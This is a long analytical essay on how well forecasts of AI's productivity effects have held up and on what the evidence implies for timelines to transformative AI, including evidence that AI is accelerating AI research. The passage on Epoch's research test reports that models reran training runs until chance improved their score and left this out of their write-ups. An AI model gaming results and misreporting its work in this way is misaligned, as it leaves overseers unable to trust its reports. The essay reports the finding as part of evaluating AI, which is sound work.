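Exposure counts are useful for predicting which jobs AI will reach, but they have a poor record of predicting what happens to those jobs. Anthropic's economists cite a study that classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Ten years later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. An exposure count gives an upper limit on how much work a technology could change. To turn it into a growth rate, forecasters needed other inputs, which Goldman took from studies of older AI and McKinsey from adoption scenarios.

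Forecasts that added up the value of individual use cases did worst, mainly because no result could prove them wrong. McKinsey's estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year assumed full adoption and had no date. If companies were already getting a good part of that value, it should show up in their accounts, but Slok finds inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Many things besides AI affect those figures, but in McKinsey's own 2026 survey, too, most organizations had yet to turn individual productivity into financial results. McKinsey's list of uses was a better guide to where companies would try AI. Customer service and marketing were both near the top, and in 2024 Briggs named marketing, chatbots and data analysis among the most common uses.

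The task formula held up best, though more as a way to organize evidence than as a forecast. Each input can be checked separately against later data to find where a forecast went wrong, which is impossible with a single growth rate taken from the history of electricity. The formula has two serious gaps. It doesn't show how saved time turns into output, and it doesn't determine how long the gain will take. According to Cunningham, economists at the International Monetary Fund used Acemoglu's inputs for exposure, adoption and saving in a later forecast for Europe, but expected a gain of about 1% within five years instead of ten. They chose the shorter period because the formula leaves out AI's longer-run effects on the economy.

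The history of electric motors and computers rightly led Goldman's economists to expect that gains might take many years, which kept the timing in their forecast from being wrong. But the same history led Aghion and Bunel to expect gains to start in 2024, and Peng's later work on computers implies clear gains only from about 2030. Economists can fit the history to almost any date by choosing when to start counting, and the size of past booms is no better a guide. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, thinks the US would be fortunate if AI matched the computer boom.

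Surveys of experts have a longer record than the other methods. Since the early 1990s, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected ten-year forecasts of US productivity growth. Kishor (2026), in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, compared them with what happened:

| Date of forecast | Median forecast, yearly growth | Actual growth over the next decade |
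|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 1.5% | 2.1–2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known |

The forecasters followed recent productivity growth and missed both turning points. They lowered their forecast to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, and began to raise it only a year later. If productivity has grown 2.2% a year since that survey, it would have to slow to about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade for the 1.3% forecast to be right. That forecast looks wrong too, but it covers all productivity growth, so AI needn't be the reason.

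The survey by Karger and colleagues is better designed, because it covered AI's economic effects separately from its abilities. But its 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 forecasters with strong records answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so their forecasts are too recent to score. The professional forecasters' history gives reason to expect that such groups will revise their forecasts only after productivity has changed.

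### How much less than four years can show

Early productivity data can be misleading. Kishor notes that in February 1997, with the computer boom already under way, official figures showed productivity growth of only 0.8% for 1996. Years of revisions raised that to 2.7%, a correction larger than the whole yearly effect in Goldman's headline forecast. An economist who judged the optimistic forecasts about computers in early 1997 would have rejected them shortly before the evidence began to support them. Some of the correction came from a one-time decision to count software as investment, but AI could expose other gaps in the statistics.

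Slow adoption makes it even harder to judge the forecasts this early. On Arnon's timetable, only about 4% of the gain expected by 2035 would arrive by the end of 2026. If Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% followed the same curve, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.3% so far, or output per hour by about 0.5%. That matches Furman's estimate and is close to Acemoglu's forecast at a steady rate.

The data already rule out large gains that start immediately and continue steadily, such as 1.5 points a year from 2023 or the nearly 3 points in the Brookings chart. They don't yet rule out the same gains starting later. They also don't confirm the forecasts of small gains, because almost everyone who expected gains to come slowly also expected a low figure in 2026.

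Goldman's forecast can first be tested in 2027, but the boost to growth it gives for that year is only 0.1 points, half the size of the latest routine revision to a single year's productivity growth. If the boost then rises in equal steps to 0.4 points in 2034, it will have added about 0.7% to GDP by the end of 2030. Acemoglu's forecast, converted to output per hour and spread evenly, comes to about 0.8% by the same date. The dated forecasts of the two best-known opponents in this debate will therefore be almost impossible to tell apart for at least another four years. By the end of 2033, when Acemoglu's ten-year forecast period ends, the totals will be about 1.6% for Goldman and 1.1% for Acemoglu.

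## What the record implies for transformative AI timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, and some researchers now expect it within a few years. A common objection starts from the small gains that economists have measured so far:

- If AI were close to transforming the economy, it would already have raised output a great deal.
- AI has barely raised output.
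- Therefore AI isn't close to transforming the economy.

The claim that AI has barely raised output holds up well. Even the highest estimate of the US gain so far, about 1.7%, is roughly one ordinary year of productivity growth. The true gain may be a little larger because investment in new procedures goes unmeasured, but it is not on the scale of an industrial revolution.

The claim that AI would already have had a large effect is the weak point. It assumes that output rises steadily as AI becomes more capable, but output hasn't risen steadily over the past year.

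### Sixteen times the score, the same productivity growth

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score thus rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than its average annual growth since 2019.

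Part of the explanation is that the productivity figures end in September, so they can't include any effect of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November. The projects are also more self-contained than most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

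A model can also improve a lot before it becomes reliable enough to work alone. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 69% of the time completes 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each step right 92% of the time completes a little over 40%. Completing 90% of projects requires getting each step right 99% of the time. Most employers who want to hand over the work entirely will wait for about 99% reliability per step, so much of the economic gain may come from the last few percentage points.

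Mathematics shows an even wider gap between AI's ability and economic output. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. This had almost no direct effect on GDP, because few people work as mathematicians and proofs are not sold.

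### How a few remaining tasks hold back output

*AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), a blog post about a growth economist's talk, attributes the gap to "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. As with the Baumol effect, the problem arises when people need several things together and only some become cheap. The economist's computer has about a hundred million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the economist still has to choose the questions, the theory and the data.

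In the economist's model, an unlimited supply of software would make the US only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. The calculation can be extended to larger shares. If tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one-half), and people do the same amount of all other work as before, then:

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the economy that AI can supply without limit)

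| Share AI can supply without limit | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% higher |
| 10% | 11% higher |
| 50% | 2 times as high |
| 90% | 10 times as high |
| 99% | 100 times as high |

A measured gain of around 1% puts the US near the top of this table. That is strong evidence that AI can't yet replace half of all work at low cost. It doesn't show how quickly the share of work AI can replace will grow, and the largest gains come near the end of that growth.

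Simulations with the economist's model give similar results. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.3% by 2050, although it eventually reaches 50%. Several versions of the model look almost the same for 75 years before diverging widely. In a faster simulation, where machines improve by 10% a year at every task, growth passes 25% a year by 2050. The economist considers that version too aggressive and the historical one probably too cautious.

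A good counterargument is that an AI that could do everything a remote employee does wouldn't require firms to redesign their work, the way electric motors did. Firms could assign it jobs much as they do new staff, and output should rise soon after. This is a reason to expect large gains once AI reaches that level, but not while it still fails at more than half of freelance projects. Experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only about 4% a year even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

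### What should change before growth does

Productivity statistics may be among the last places where a transformation becomes visible. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), a set of slides for a Bank of England talk in June, lists the signs of an economic take-off in the order they would appear. First, money, chips and skilled people flow into AI, and its abilities improve quickly. Later, science outside AI speeds up and office work loses value compared with other work. Robots then reduce the value of physical work in the same way, and rapid economic growth comes last.

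The early signs are present, but they would also appear in an investment boom that ended badly. Sales are a better test, because customers have to decide that the product is worth its price. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year.

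Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after 144% in the second, according to its securities filing. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year. If AI companies' revenue were 0.1% of world output and kept growing that fast, it would pass 2% within two years, and AI's effects would be hard to miss. But companies can pay for AI for some time before they learn whether it makes them more productive.

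### A route that doesn't need wide adoption

The argument from small gains also assumes that AI has to spread through the economy before it can become transformative. It might instead become much more capable by speeding up AI research, which takes place in a handful of companies. This would barely show up in national statistics at first, because statisticians generally value a company's own research at what it costs. If researchers achieved ten times as much for the same pay, measured output wouldn't change until the company sold something better.

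Patel thinks AI is particularly well suited to this kind of research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, and proving many conjectures gives them only part of that understanding. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, which they can test directly. A system that keeps combining known ideas could therefore be very valuable to them even if it never produced a deep theory.

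In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But Patel argues that AI with a narrow skill in AI research could produce more general AI, just as the transformer, which researchers designed to improve translation, became the architecture behind today's language models.

One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A model's score on a poorly chosen test can rise without the model becoming more useful. Patel answers that some measures are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. That works for some research, but a company also has to decide whether its model gives sound business advice, which it can't do with a score.

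### Conflicting evidence from the laboratories

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

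Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that an index Anthropic compiles from many test scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast on the main estimate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) and about 1.3 times as fast on the figure for all developers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change.

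Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the publicly released models could argue for a single jump in spring 2026 instead of faster progress throughout, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends partly on models that outsiders can't test.

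Faster progress can have other causes. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

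Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. Its index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

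*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do a whole research project alone. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, asked each to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

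Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models did better but still didn't match the published method, even though they probably knew it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents did the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had studied those questions rejected both sets of conclusions.

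Epoch's test doesn't refute METR's finding, because AI that can't complete a project alone may still save researchers a great deal of time. The test does count against the idea that AI can already replace the researchers. The reports from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are harder to reconcile, but they cover different companies, models and indexes. There is good evidence of an acceleration at one leading company, though its size is very uncertain. Nobody outside the companies has good evidence that the acceleration will continue to build on itself.

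### Ten times the research for twice the progress

Research has bottlenecks too. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher who didn't work on the Anthropic assessment, calculates that researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

Korinek's slides give figures that illustrate the first step. The computing power used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it about 2.5 times as effective. Together they multiply a model's effective computing power by 10 each year. Doubling that pace means multiplying it by 100. If computing power still grows fourfold, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 25 instead of 2.5:

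log 25 ÷ log 2.5 = 3.5

Algorithms would therefore have to improve 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's own assumptions give a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 times because its size and causes are uncertain.

The next step allows for experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as their labor:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

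With computing power fixed, research labor must rise by a factor of four to nine for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this factor to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but people's estimates of their own speed have been badly wrong before.

An earlier estimate was much lower. Kwa, also of METR, calculated from the growth in Anthropic's code that its researchers had become a little more than twice as productive by the second quarter of 2026, though some colleagues disagreed. By Cotra's formula, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast and speed up overall progress by about 16%. The researchers may have sped up a great deal since then. If they haven't, one of the estimates is probably wrong. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more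 than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The same formula limits how far the process can go. If AI made research labor a hundred times as productive but computing power stayed the same, algorithms would improve only ten times as fast. The limit is stricter if labor can't replace experiments at all. If training runs take up half of a project's time, speeding up everything else can at most double its pace.

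METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that both sides of this debate rely on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

### Why forecasters disagree about the date

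In November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A few months earlier, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. His main reason for changing his mind was the speed of progress in mathematics. He also cited the METR report and OpenAI's figures on its own staff, where the heaviest tenth of users increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Those figures measure how much researchers use AI rather than any increase in their discoveries.

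In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The main reason for both estimates is doubt that better AI can keep accelerating research with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the chance of such an explosion by then above 50% and thinks companies will probably automate AI research completely in 2027.

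The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be transformative but to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into useful products, and organizations and laws then have to adapt. They also doubt that test scores are strong evidence of usefulness in real work, where mistakes can have serious consequences and many tasks have no clear measure of success.

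The productivity record supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than it supports Patel, because use has spread quickly while finished output has risen slowly. But the record is mainly evidence about how long capable AI takes to change the economy. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon much more capable AI will exist, and productivity statistics contain almost no information about that.

Even if Patel is right about 2030, economic growth might not rise sharply that year. An AI that surpassed every expert would need power plants, factories and permission to act. It could help people build or obtain these faster, but the weak links would still slow it down.

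### How much a small effect should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move someone between two views:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation on one view ÷ its chance on the other)

Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2035, which is odds of 0.43. By late 2026, AI has raised US output by less than 2%. If transformative AI isn't coming by 2035, a result that small was about 95% likely. If it is coming, the result was still about 80% likely, because adoption takes time and the largest gains come late. These percentages are only illustrations:

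0.43 × (0.80 ÷ 0.95) = 0.36

Odds of 0.36 equal a probability of 27%, so the small effect has lowered the estimate by only 3 points, from 30%. If someone thought a small effect was just 20% likely if transformative AI was near, their estimate would instead fall from 30% to 8%. The argument from productivity therefore depends on how confident one can be that large gains would have appeared by now if transformative AI was near.

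The small effect is stronger evidence about when economic gains would appear on the way to transformative AI than about whether transformative AI will arrive. Suppose the original 30% consisted of a 10% chance of transformative AI with early economic gains and a 20% chance of transformative AI with late ones. If a small effect by 2026 was 40% likely with early gains and certain with late ones, the chance of the early-gains case falls from 10% to 4%, while the chance of the late-gains case rises from 20% to 22%.

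Later observations could move the odds much further. The table starts from 27% and applies each observation separately, again with invented probabilities.

| Observation | Likelihood if transformative AI comes by 2035 | Likelihood if it doesn't | New chance if it happens | New chance if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, AI repeatedly matches human research methods it has never seen | 70% | 30% | 46% | 13% |
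| By the end of 2029, pay for office work falls clearly behind pay for manual work | 50% | 15% | 55% | 18% |
| By the end of 2031, US output per hour has grown more than 4% a year for three years | 40% | 2% | 88% | 18% |

Rapid productivity growth would be the most convincing of these, because it almost never happens without a major change in the economy, but it would also arrive last. A failed research test would lower the estimate more than any other result in the table, and it would come four years before the productivity figures. Epoch AI has started on another early measure by listing more than sixty tasks in AI research and rating how far AI can automate each one.

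The rows aren't independent, so the gains can't be multiplied together. AI that matched human researchers in 2027 would make rapid productivity growth more likely, so seeing both would be weaker evidence than seeing two unrelated results. It would be particularly informative if AI could do most research and office work by the early 2030s but output per hour still grew at 2% a year, because the obstacle would then have to be adoption, physical shortages or the tasks that only people could do.
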